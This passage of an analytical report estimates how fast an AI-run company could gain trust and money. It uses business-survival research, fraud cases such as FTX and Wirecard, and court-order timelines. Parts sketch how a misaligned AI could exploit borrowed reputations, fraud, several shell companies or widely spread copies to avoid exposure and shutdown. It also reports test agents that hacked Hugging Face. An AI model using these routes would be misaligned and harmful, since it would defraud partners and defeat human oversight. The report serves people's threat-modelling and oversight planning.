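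One objection is that death rates may fall with age because weak organisations die first. Suppose 50 of 100 new firms are weak, with a 40% chance of closing each year, and the other 50 are strong, with a 5% chance. In the first year, 22.5% of all the firms close. In the fifth year, only about 10% of those still open close, because most of the weak ones have already gone. The death rate has more than halved, although no firm has become safer or better trusted. Singh and Lumsden take this objection seriously, but note that Hannan later allowed for hidden differences between organisations and still found that death rates fell with age.

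Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, found a different pattern among German businesses. The risk of closing was low at first, rose to a peak and then declined, which they called a "liability of adolescence". A new firm can survive for a while on its founders' money and goodwill, and the founders usually want to give it a fair trial before giving up. *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses* found that the same pattern fitted a range of industries fairly well.

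Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, think the disagreement is largely about when to start counting. Business registers leave out attempts that collapse before registration, so they followed 1,030 American start-ups from the founders' first steps. The risk of closing was 3.1% a month at the beginning and 1.5% by the 40th month, with no early safe period, though elsewhere the paper gives its highest rate as 2.6% a month. At 3.1% a month, nearly a third of start-ups would close within a year, compared with about a sixth at 1.5%. The risk in the German data peaked at 1.8% a month.

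An AI's company would probably be more like the German firms, because it could register within a day and might start with plenty of money. Its survival during the first year would then be weak evidence that anyone trusted it.

Recent US figures show the same long-term decline in risk. Fairlie (2026), in *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States*, puts first-year survival at 77.9% in 2025, slightly lower than the year before. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), part of the federal Small Business Administration, gives averages for 1994 to 2022, from which the yearly closure rates below follow:

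| Age | Share of original businesses still open at the end | Average share of remaining businesses closing each year |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | 49.2% | 13% |
| Next five years | 33.9% | 7% |
| Five years after that | 25.5% | 6% |

These figures cover workplaces with employees, including new branches of old companies. A company that an AI ran without employees would not appear in them.

A cautious partner might prefer an older firm because it is more likely to survive. If a customer needs a supplier for five years, a typical new firm has about a 49% chance of lasting that long, compared with 69% for a firm that has already survived five years and must last another five. The table does not show that trust takes five years, because firms close for many reasons, including a founder's retirement, and some new firms win important customers in their first month.

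### Early steps that help

Founders can improve their chances by making an organisation look established early. *Legitimating first* (Delmar and Shane, 2004) studied 223 new Swedish ventures started in the first nine months of 1998. Ventures were less likely to disband if their founders had taken steps to gain legitimacy, such as completing a business plan and setting up a legal entity. These founders also found it easier to move on to other tasks, such as getting resources.

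Yang and Aldrich similarly found that what founders did after starting mattered more than most of the advantages they started with. These activities included hiring an accountant, joining a trade association and registering with the government. The results held after they allowed for whether the business was earning money.

An AI with a human founder could complete most of these steps in a week or two, but it might gain less from them than the Swedish founders did. People who write a business plan may already be more committed to their business, and that commitment could explain part of the result. Writing a plan also took real effort in 1998. Now that AI can write a good one in minutes, a lender learns much less from receiving one and has more reason to ask for something that takes years to produce.

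### Three kinds of legitimacy and a threshold

In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy, each based on a different reason for accepting an organisation. Suppose an unknown company wants to rent a building for its servers.

- Pragmatic legitimacy means that dealing with the organisation serves my interests. The landlord accepts the company because it offers a year's rent in advance.
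- Moral legitimacy means that the organisation is doing the right thing. The neighbours accept the company because they think data centres are good for the town and that this one follows the rules.
- Cognitive legitimacy means that people take the organisation for granted. Nobody asks whether the company should be there, any more than they would ask about a post office.

Suchman thought that pragmatic legitimacy was the easiest to gain, and that cognitive legitimacy was the hardest to gain but the most durable. An AI with money could get the landlord's agreement in days, and for many purposes that would be enough. It would take much longer for people to take for granted that an AI ran the company, and paying rent would not resolve a moral objection to that.

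Zimmerman and Zeitz (2002), in *Beyond survival*, treat legitimacy as a resource that helps a new venture get other resources, such as money and staff. They propose that a venture struggles to find anyone who will deal with it until it passes a "legitimacy threshold", after which it can attract the resources it needs to grow. If they are right, trust may not build at a steady rate. A company might get no reply from 30 suppliers, then hear back from several after it signs one respected customer.

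The theory gives no estimate of how long a company takes to reach the threshold. Researchers would first need a way to measure the threshold, which Nagy, Rutherford and colleagues (2017) worked on in *Development of the legitimacy threshold scale*. The threshold probably also differs between partners, because a cloud provider that takes payment by card has little to lose from a bad customer, while a pension fund that buys a company's 20-year bonds could lose nearly all the money it invested.

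### Records that take months or years

Some partners turn their threshold into a written rule. These are common examples:

| Who asks | Record they usually want | What a newer company can offer |
|---|---|---|
| A bank making an ordinary business loan | Two or three years of accounts | Property as security, or a personal guarantee |
| A public authority in the EU | Up to three years of turnover figures, and similar work from the past three years (five for construction) | Other suitable documents, or the resources of an established partner |
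| A US federal agency that scores past performance | Similar contracts, often from the past three years | The record of its managers, subcontractors or a predecessor company |
| Hong Kong's main stock exchange | Three financial years of trading | Private investment, or a special route for certain types of company |
| A customer that wants a SOC 2 Type 2 security report | Three to twelve months of working controls | A Type 1 report, which covers controls on a single date |

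Running extra copies of an AI doesn't shorten the periods in the middle column, because each company has to build up its own three years of accounts. But the periods can overlap. A company that began trading in January 2027 could complete a security audit, a year of tax filings and its first public contracts while it built up those accounts, and would have all of these early in 2030.

The last column matters more for an estimate, because few of these rules shut out new companies entirely. Under US federal law, an agency must not rate a bidder with no track record favourably or unfavourably on past performance. The bidder gets a neutral rating, but it may still lose a close contest to a rival with an excellent one.

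A company can hold its first public offering without three years of history, as long as it provides audited accounts for the time it has existed. A US company has traditionally needed 12 months of complete and punctual reports to the SEC before it could use Form S-3, the short registration form for later offerings. The form lets a company register securities in advance and sell them within days when prices are good. A company without that record can use a longer form, but this takes more preparation, and an SEC review may delay the offering. The SEC put changes to this system on its agenda in 2025, so the 12-month requirement may have changed.

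Governments can also abolish track-record requirements. In July 2024, Britain's financial regulator stopped requiring a three-year revenue record from most companies joining the London market, because it wanted to attract more listings.

### Borrowing someone else's reputation

The best-known study of borrowed reputation, by Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels (1999), examined about 300 young biotechnology firms backed by venture capital. Investors find such firms hard to judge because their first product may be ten years away. Firms with prominent business partners or corporate investors went public sooner, and at higher valuations, than comparable firms without them.

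Prominent partners may have picked better firms. The study compared firms with similar patents and other achievements to try to account for this. It also found that prominent partners helped most when a firm's quality was hardest to judge, as we would expect if investors were using the partner's name in place of a track record. But the study was observational, so the partners may still have known something about the firms that the researchers didn't.

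*The social structure of new venture funding* (2002) argues that research on new firms should pay more attention to how unequally resources are distributed within an industry. Being new is a much smaller handicap for some founders than for others.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025. On 15 July, 147 days later, the company said it had raised about $2 billion, at a reported valuation of $12 billion. The investors included Nvidia and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The company had not yet released a product and was too new to have a year of accounts. But investors already knew the earlier work of Murati and her team of researchers, who came from OpenAI and other leading laboratories.

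A company that is trusted because of its people can lose that trust when they leave. Three of Thinking Machines' co-founders had gone to Meta or OpenAI by the end of January 2026. The company is also an extreme case from a period when investors were eager to fund AI, so 147 days is close to the fastest a new company could expect to raise such a sum.

Buying an old firm is a slower way to gain a reputation, but it doesn't require a famous founder. In the earlier example of the 20-person hosting firm, an AI's company completed the purchase in 43 business days, or about nine weeks. If the firm had traded for ten years, the buyer would get ten years of accounts, customer references and payment history, none of which comes with a shelf company. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) reports that US workplaces opened before March 1993 made up 14% of all workplaces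 in March 2025 but had 38% of the jobs, while those less than a year old had 3% of the jobs. Most of the staff and customers an AI might want are therefore already with older organisations.

A company's accounts stay valid after it is sold, but trust in it may not last. A lender can review its loan when the owner changes, and important customers may leave if the managers they know leave.

### What an AI with no reputation could borrow

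An AI that wanted to use somebody else's reputation would have several possible sources, and the time needed differs greatly between them.

An AI system can gain trust most quickly through an organisation where it already works. If a well-known manufacturer lets the system handle its purchasing, suppliers will answer the system's emails on the first day because they trust the manufacturer. The system doesn't have to buy anything or persuade anyone first, but it loses this benefit as soon as the manufacturer removes its access.

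A respected human could also act as founder or director. This could persuade others to deal with the company within weeks, but such people have reputations to protect and would normally want to know what the company did and who made its decisions. Investors who thought they were backing the founder's judgement might feel deceived if they learned that an AI was in charge. Their trust in the founder would not automatically extend to the AI, and some could have grounds to sue.

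Professional endorsers are slower. A venture-capital firm may investigate for weeks or months before investing. An auditor can examine a company's opening balance sheet early on, but can't give an opinion on a year's results until the year is over. Both also have reason to be careful, since a bad endorsement damages their own business.

A new company run by an AI may also benefit from the reputation of the AI's developer. Someone who has used a particular model for two years without trouble may be fairly comfortable dealing with a company that runs on it. Every copy of the model could benefit from work that other copies had already done, and human start-ups have no close equivalent. A misaligned AI that behaved well while it was weak could use this shared record instead of building a separate one for each new company. But one serious incident with a model could make partners wary of every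 company using it. In November 2026, for example, California's freeway ban covered all of Waymo's driverless cars, although only some of them had been involved in the incidents.

Finally, money can replace some of the trust. Besides paying in advance, a new customer can leave a deposit or put the payment in escrow, where a third party holds it until both sides have done what they promised. These arrangements are least useful when the seller could lose more than the deal is worth. A laboratory that supplies dangerous materials, for example, can't protect itself from their misuse by asking for a larger deposit.

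A reasonable guess is that an AI with money and a cooperative but unknown human owner would need a few days to find suppliers who accept payment in advance, two or three months to buy a small firm with a track record, and one to three years to build a comparable record itself. With a famous founder, it might be able to raise money within a few months, but it would still lack the three years of accounts that a lender or exchange might require.

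## What fast-growing frauds show about the speed of gaining trust

A real track record takes one to three years to build, but some organisations have got money and standing without one. Their histories give some evidence of how quickly an organisation can gain trust it doesn't deserve.

The best-known recent case is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that opened in May 2019. The Trade's *FTX Trading raises $400 million in Series C funding round* put FTX's valuation at $32 billion in January 2022, after the company had raised $1.8 billion in six months. FTX was bankrupt by November 2022. The table compares it with four other organisations and with Operation Gold Rush, the investigators' name for an alleged fraud against Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people.

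| Organisation | Founded | Peak standing | Money obtained | Who vouched for it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | 2019 | $32 billion valuation, January 2022 | $1.8 billion from investors in six months, and about $8 billion of customers' money | Singapore's state investor Temasek, a Canadian pension fund and others | A leaked balance sheet and a rush of withdrawals, November 2022 |
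| Luckin Coffee | 2017 | US listing, May 2019 | About $865 million from shares and bonds | Investment banks and prominent US investors | A short seller's report, then its own auditor, early 2020 |
| Theranos (blood tests) | 2003 | $9 billion valuation, 2014 | Over $700 million | Two former secretaries of state on its board, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens | Former employees and a newspaper, October 2015 |
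| Wirecard (payments) | 1999 | Entry to Germany's main share index, September 2018 | About €3.2 billion from lenders and bondholders | Its auditor, EY | Reporters and a special audit, 2019–20 |
| Feeding Our Future (children's meals) | 2016 | Nearly $200 million of public money in 2021 | About $244 million over four years | Minnesota's education department, which let it sponsor meal sites | State officials and the FBI, January 2022 |
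| Operation Gold Rush | Bought existing companies | $10.6 billion of claims by June 2025 | About $941 million | Medicare, which had approved the companies before their sale | Unusual billing patterns |

Among the four companies with a market value, the speed varied enormously.

| Company | Time from founding to peak | Value at that point | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | 2 years 8 months | $32 billion | $1 billion |
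| Luckin Coffee | 1 year 11 months | About $4 billion | About $170 million |
| Wirecard | 19 years | About €24 billion | About €105 million |
| Theranos | 11 years | $9 billion | About $70 million |

These averages understate the speed near the end. FTX's valuation rose by more than 75%, or over $2 billion a month, in its last six months of fundraising.

Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota charity, grew fastest in proportion to its size. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOJ charges Minnesota nonprofit in $248 million COVID fraud case* gives the FBI's figures for its yearly payments. The charity received $307,000 in 2018, about $3.5 million the next year and almost $43 million the year after that. In 2021 it received $197.9 million, about 645 times as much as three years earlier.

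Luckin's first two years mostly show how fast a real business can grow when investors are generous, so they are limited evidence of how fast a fraud can gain trust. The company already had 2,100 shops by the time it filed to list, according to Restaurant Business. The SEC alleged that it invented more than $300 million of sales starting in April 2019, a month before its listing. It survived the scandal and later overtook Starbucks in China.

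The five organisations took a median of five years to go from founding to peak. Thinking Machines Lab, an honest company, raised more money much sooner. It took 147 days to announce that it had raised about $2 billion, because investors already knew its founder's work.

### One party's approval counted as everyone's check

After FTX collapsed, John Ray, who had overseen Enron's bankruptcy, became its chief executive. His court filing described "a complete absence of trustworthy financial information" (Fortune, 2022). Some of the world's most sophisticated investors had recently valued the company at tens of billions of dollars (Axios, *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2022).

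Each investor could see that others with good reputations had invested, and it was natural to assume they had checked carefully. Suppose five investors consider a fraudulent company, and a careful check has a 50% chance of catching the fraud. If all five check independently, the company fools everyone only about 3% of the time. If only the first checks and the other four rely on the first, it fools everyone half the time. In both cases, a company that fools everyone has five respectable backers, so a sixth investor can't tell from their names how many of them checked.

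Relying on an endorsement is often reasonable, and it helps honest young firms too. It fails when the endorser didn't examine what mattered. Henry Kissinger and George Shultz gave Theranos's board prestige, but neither was an expert on blood tests.

Wirecard's supporters included Germany's financial supervisor. In February 2019, after critical articles in the *Financial Times*, the supervisor banned new bets against the company's shares for two months. It then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters. Investors could easily conclude that the authorities had looked into the accusations and rejected them. The decisive check was to ask Wirecard's supposed banks directly. In June 2020, when the company was 21 years old, two Philippine banks that supposedly held €1.9 billion for it said it wasn't their customer. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

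Feeding Our Future was supposed to be one of the checks. It sponsored sites that served meals to children and passed federal money to those sites. Sponsors kept 10–15% of the money as a fee, according to the IRS's *U.S. Attorney announces federal charges against 47 defendants*, so the charity earned more when its sites claimed more. The government also waived some of the programme's usual requirements during the pandemic.

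State officials noticed the charity's rapid growth early. The charity sued them, and the state education department resumed payments while it alerted federal investigators, News From The States reported, so much of the money went out after officials had become suspicious. The charity's founder, Aimee Bock, denied stealing anything, but a jury convicted her, according to the Justice Department's announcement of charges against the case's 75th defendant.

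According to the IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025), the criminal group in the Operation Gold Rush case bought dozens of medical-equipment companies that could already bill Medicare, then rapidly submitted billions of dollars in false claims. Medicare had approved these companies under earlier owners, so its approval was no evidence about the new owners. These are allegations, though Medtrade reported in February 2026 that one defendant was awaiting sentencing.

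Government analysts spotted the unusual billing. CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025) says officials withheld all but about $41 million of the $4.45 billion Medicare was due to pay. Private insurers that top up Medicare's coverage paid about $900 million. These insurers normally follow Medicare's decision on whether a claim is covered, which may explain why they lost over 20 times as much as Medicare.

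The Spokesman-Review reports that the investigation took two years and that Medicare representatives were unsure what to do when a patient complained. A sudden rise in claims after a change of owner is easy to measure, so a programme that rechecks companies at that point could catch such a scheme much earlier.

### When a government removed its own delays

In spring 2020 the US government deliberately dropped most of its usual checks on small-business loans. Its Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) offered loans that businesses didn't have to repay if they spent the money on wages and certain other costs. The Small Business Administration (SBA) launched the programme in a week and said it then processed more than 14 years' worth of loans in under 14 days. ABA Banking Journal's *SBA Report* (2020) counted 1.66 million loans worth $342.3 billion by 16 April, when the first funds ran out.

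This speed was possible because the SBA relied on applicants to vouch for themselves. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed each loan in full, so a lender lost nothing if the borrower was a fraud. GAO's *Improved Controls Needed for Referring Likely Fraud in SBA's Pandemic Loan Programs* (2025) found that before its full screening process was running, the SBA had approved about 66% of the PPP money and paid out about 55% of the money in a related disaster loan programme.

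Official estimates of the fraud differ widely. The SBA's inspector general estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion in loans from the two programmes, about 17% of the total, was potentially fraudulent. The SBA's own estimate of likely fraud was $36 billion, about 3%. It drew on staff reviews of suspicious files, so it probably left out many loans that merely looked odd, but also frauds that the reviews missed.

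An independent study supports a figure between the two, though only for PPP. The McCombs School of Business's *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that two finance professors found at least one sign of possible misreporting in 12% of PPP loans, worth $64 billion. The share was 23% for loans from online "fintech" lenders.

Checks seem to have greatly reduced fraud once they were in place. The SBA estimated that 86% of the fraud occurred in the first nine months, according to CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans*. About 62% of the money in the two programmes went out before full screening was in place. If those two periods roughly match, a dollar lent early was almost four times as likely to go to a fraud as a dollar lent later. Some of that drop may have come from a lack of new fraudsters rather than better checks.

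The government might have avoided much of the fraud while still paying quickly. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (2025) estimates that using data to vet applicants before paying them could have prevented over $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, including unemployment benefits. LaFountain's *Opportunities to Improve Management of Fraud Risks, Improper Payments, and Contracting Programs* (2025) estimates that controls the SBA added later saved more than $30 billion.

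Britain had a similar experience. Hogan Lovells' *Final Report of the COVID-19 Counter-Fraud Commissioner* puts losses to fraud, error and waste across more than 140 pandemic schemes at £10.9 billion, of which the government had recovered only about £1.8 billion.

These programmes show that a government can pay strangers within days if it decides to. They would have been less useful to an AI that wanted a large sum for one organisation. The average early PPP loan was about $206,000, so reaching $1 billion would have taken nearly 4,900 loans. Borrowers also had to have been in business on 15 February 2020, before the programme existed. And an AI can't count on an emergency happening when it needs money.

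### How long frauds last before someone notices

The famous cases are too few to show how long a fraud usually lasts. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years.

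Most of these cases involved people stealing from their employers rather than organisations deceiving outsiders. Two smaller groups are closer to the cases in the table. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight for ordinary employees, and frauds involving false financial statements lasted 24 months. Two years is therefore a better starting estimate for a company whose leaders are dishonest than one year.

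Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, while outside auditors first detected no more than 5%. Over half the tips came from employees, so employees exposed roughly a quarter of all cases. A company that an AI ran with hardly any staff would have few employees to notice and report wrongdoing. Customers and suppliers, who also gave many of the tips, could still report it.

ACFE can count only frauds that somebody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors in 2002 and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. If they were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra frauds found among them indicate how many usually go unnoticed.

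The comparison suggests that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The true share may be even lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

If the same proportion held for the frauds in the examiners' survey, the median fraud would never come to light. But Dyck and colleagues studied large companies that mostly had real products and customers. An established company can hide a false number in its accounts more easily than a new company can hide that it has no business.

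### Why the famous cases are poor evidence of typical speed

People know about FTX because it obtained billions of dollars. Nobody keeps a list of the fraudulent companies that applied to a bank or an investor and got nothing, so the number of attempts is unknown. If 1,000 people tried to do what FTX did and one succeeded, that success would show that 32 months can be enough, but a new attempt would have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding.

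Selection also works in the other direction, because the table leaves out frauds that nobody has discovered. Some may have grown faster than any in the table. The more cautious ones probably grew slowly, since rapid growth drew attention to Feeding Our Future.

Unusual circumstances also helped the fastest-growing frauds. FTX raised its money during a cryptocurrency boom, when investors competed to put money into exchanges. Feeding Our Future grew while pandemic rules made it hard to inspect sites in person. How fast they grew is therefore not a good guide to what would happen in an ordinary year.

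Every organisation in the table also had humans representing it. Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX gave interviews and testified to Congress, and Elizabeth Holmes recruited Theranos's directors partly by meeting them in person. An AI could write a better investment proposal than either of them, but it would need a person to attend the meetings and sign the documents. That person might ask questions, demand a large share of the money or report the scheme.

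Two to three years is a reasonable lower limit for how long an unknown private company takes to reach a multibillion-dollar valuation in normal conditions. The expected time would be longer, because the large majority of attempts fail. A company can raise much smaller sums sooner, and buying an organisation that already has an official approval avoids most of the wait.

### Whether an AI would mind being found out

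Exposure destroys most of what a fraud has gained, but it may come too late. FTX went bankrupt about nine months after reaching its $32 billion valuation. Luckin admitted the false sales ten and a half months after its listing, and Wirecard collapsed 21 months after joining the German index. An AI that needed a respectable company for only six months, perhaps to order equipment, might get what it wanted before anyone investigated. The AI would also not fear prison, although its human directors would.

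How much an AI could keep would depend on what it had bought. FTX's bankruptcy managers recovered enough to repay most customers the value of their accounts as of November 2022. They raised over $1.3 billion of this by selling shares in Anthropic that FTX had bought for $500 million. In Operation Gold Rush, the authorities had seized only $27.7 million by mid-2025, about 3% of the money paid out. A data centre is easy to find and has a registered owner, but nobody can take back computing time that an AI has already used.

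An exposed AI could lose far more than one company. Investigators might trace the company's actions to a particular model, and the developer could then restrict every copy of it. An AI that still depended on people's cooperation would therefore have strong reasons to avoid exposure, unless it expected to stop needing that cooperation before anyone found out.

Using several companies would raise the risk that at least one is exposed. Suppose an AI runs ten fraudulent companies for six months, and each has a one-third chance of exposure in that time, as in the examiners' survey. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten stay hidden is about 2%. If only a third of frauds ever come to light, each company's risk falls to about 11%, and the chance that all ten stay hidden rises to 31%. If the companies shared an owner or bank account, finding one could lead investigators to the rest.

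## Courts and emergency orders in a contest with an AI

Once investigators suspect that a company is acting for a misaligned AI, they can ask a court to freeze the company's money or cut off its servers. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours or days, before a full hearing. An ordinary lawsuit can take years to reach trial, and unless a judge intervenes, whoever holds the servers usually keeps using them in the meantime.

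### Waiting for a trial

U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* puts the median time from filing to a civil trial at 33.7 months in the year to June 2026. The median varies widely by district. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which also covers the other circuits, shows 18.8 months in the Eastern District of Virginia, 66.4 in Washington, D.C., and 73.3 in the Eastern District of California.

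Of the 355,243 civil cases that federal courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,462, or about 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. Most of the others settle, or a judge dismisses them. The median civil case now ends in 6.9 months.

*Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the median wait for a county court trial in England was 55.9 weeks in April to June 2026, or 41 weeks for small claims. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases at the end of June, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019 (Ministry of Justice, *Courts data*, 2026). It finished 27,837 cases in the previous three months, so the backlog is about nine months of work, but some defendants wait far longer. The Law Gazette reported that in September 2025 a London court offered a trial date of October 2029, so people who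 broke the law on an AI's behalf might not face a jury for years.

India's courts are slow for ordinary business disputes too. In the World Bank's last comparable figures, from 2019, a company there needed 1,445 days to take a standard contract dispute through court and collect its money, compared with 164 days in Singapore.

A court can move much faster if a judge agrees that waiting would do harm. When Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in July 2022, the company sued four days later, on 12 July, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes and has no juries. Twitter wanted a trial in September and Musk wanted one the following February. On 19 July the judge set the trial for October, because a long delay could damage the company. The trial date was 97 days after filing, less than a tenth of the federal median. The trial never took place, because Musk agreed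 early that month to go through with the purchase.

### Orders that take hours or days

Anyone who can bring a lawsuit in a US federal court, including a company or a government agency, can ask for a temporary restraining order. The judge generally considers four things:

- whether the applicant will probably win the case
- whether it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair if the judge waits
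- which side would suffer more from the wrong decision
- what the public interest requires

The judge can act without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that the harm would happen before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also explain any attempt to notify the other side, or why notice should not be required. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14 for good reason. A private applicant normally has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

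A longer restriction requires a preliminary injunction, which the judge can grant only after the other side receives notice. The injunction can last until the trial, so it often determines who controls an asset for two or three years.

English courts can also freeze a defendant's assets anywhere in the world before trial. The applicant needs a good arguable case and evidence of a real risk that the defendant will hide or spend the money. A judge can hear an urgent request by telephone at night, and banks must comply once they know about the order. American courts are more restricted. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally can't freeze a defendant's money just because somebody is suing for damages. Fraud regulators can still get freezes, and some state laws allow them.

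Police and prosecutors can instead seek a seizure warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the property is linked to a crime. In May 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers about 75 bitcoins. On 7 June, 30 days after the payment, a judge approved a warrant, and the FBI took back 63.7 of them the same day. The warrant gave the FBI the legal right to take the coins, but the FBI was able to do so only because it already had the secret key to the hackers' account.

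The US Treasury can block assets without going to court if the owner falls under one of its sanctions programmes. A regulator can also act by itself, as California's did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### Taking down criminal computer networks

Microsoft regularly asks courts for permission to dismantle criminals' computer networks, and these cases are probably the closest precedent for an order against an AI's servers. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes its action against Lumma, a program that criminals used to steal passwords and bank details. Microsoft filed the case in Georgia on 13 May 2025, and by the time it announced the operation on 21 May, it had a court order and had taken down, suspended or blocked about 2,300 web domains. The US Justice Department took over Lumma's control panel, while police in Europe and Japan's cybercrime centre went after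 the remaining servers, according to SecurityWeek.

Criminals had been able to buy Lumma since 2022, so the eight days in May came after more than two years of thefts. Security researchers at Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity had nearly recovered from the takedown by July.

Other cases have a similar pattern. Fox Tempest, a service that made malware look like legitimate software, started in May 2025. A year later, Microsoft unsealed its lawsuit and took hundreds of the service's virtual machines offline, according to Piracy Monitor's *Fox Tempest malware-signing service taken down by Microsoft*. Microsoft's January 2026 operation against RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters, seems to have had longer-lasting results. RedVDS has since lost more than 95% of its infrastructure, Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon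 2FA* reports.

### Most of the time passes before anyone files

The time a court takes to issue an order can be a small part of the delay. People first have to notice the problem, gather evidence and decide to sue.

| Case | Time to notice | From noticing to filing | From filing to first important order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter v. Musk, 2022 | None, because Musk announced it | 4 days | 7 days, to set a trial date |
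| Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, 2026 | None, because the government announced it | 10 days | 17 days, for an injunction |
| Colonial Pipeline ransom, 2021 | Hours | About a month | Same day |
| Lumma, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear, but it had been on sale for over two years | At most 8 days |
| Stanford fraud, 2009 | Years | About 12 years | Same day |
| California v. OpenAI, 2026 | Days | About 4 months | Pending |

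In the most extreme case, Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a bank in Antigua. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's examiners had suspected a fraud since 1997. The SEC sued in February 2009, and a judge froze Stanford's assets the same day, so a faster court would not have helped his customers. The SEC could have saved many of them from losses by deciding to sue earlier.

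The first stage would take longer if the AI hid its role well, and the second would take longer if investigators weren't sure what they had found. Estimates that count only the hours a judge needs to rule will therefore be far too short, unless someone is already watching the AI and has agreed in advance when to act.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court could have stopped the attack while it was happening, because nobody who might have asked for an order knew enough to ask.

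OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The state sued 118 days after the disclosure and 47 days after the subpoena. That is quite fast for a case of this size, but 118 days is about 47 times as long as the attack lasted.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that it has since strengthened its own safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

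The fines alone may not matter much. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the defendants would together owe $400,000. Counting every customer OpenAI allegedly misled could produce a far larger sum. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more than a fine to prevent another attack.

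### How Anthropic fought a government order

An AI acting through a company could use the courts too, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how quickly a well-funded company can do so. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the government announced it would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the Pentagon bar its products from defence work.

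Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to go to two courts because the Pentagon was relying on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against the government. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.

The final rulings were also split. The San Francisco judge found in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but on 25 September the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had won an injunction 17 days into the litigation, but the second designation stayed in force for all 200 days up to the Washington ruling.

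According to the majority opinion, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security tasks. Under that reasoning, the Pentagon could act before a supplier's AI had done any damage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. This wider definition of risk would also help a government remove a misaligned AI from military systems quickly, though it wouldn't remove the AI from anywhere else.

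### What an order can't do by itself

A judge needs a legal reason to act, and a company doesn't break the law simply by taking instructions from an AI. Anyone seeking an emergency order would have to show something like fraud, hacking or a broken contract. If the AI had so far behaved like an ordinary customer, they might have no grounds for an order.

The AI is not a legal person, so a court would also have to address its order to the company, the people acting for it or the firms that supply it. The applicant doesn't always have to know who they are, because American courts accept lawsuits against "John Doe" and English courts against "persons unknown". But someone has to know which bank account to freeze or which servers to disconnect.

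An operation that spans countries can require more than one lawsuit. In the RedVDS case, Microsoft got an order in Florida and also needed one in England, because a British company hosted the service's computers. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* reports that the English case was the company's first civil legal action outside the United States, though it had been getting American orders for well over a decade.

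Finally, someone has to carry the order out. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. It kept running because its developers had designed the central part so that nobody could change or delete it. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, partly because nobody could own software that nobody controlled. Most AI systems are much easier to stop, since they need many chips in buildings that somebody owns. An AI that had spread copies across many people's computers would be more like Tornado Cash.

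### Will AI flood the courts?

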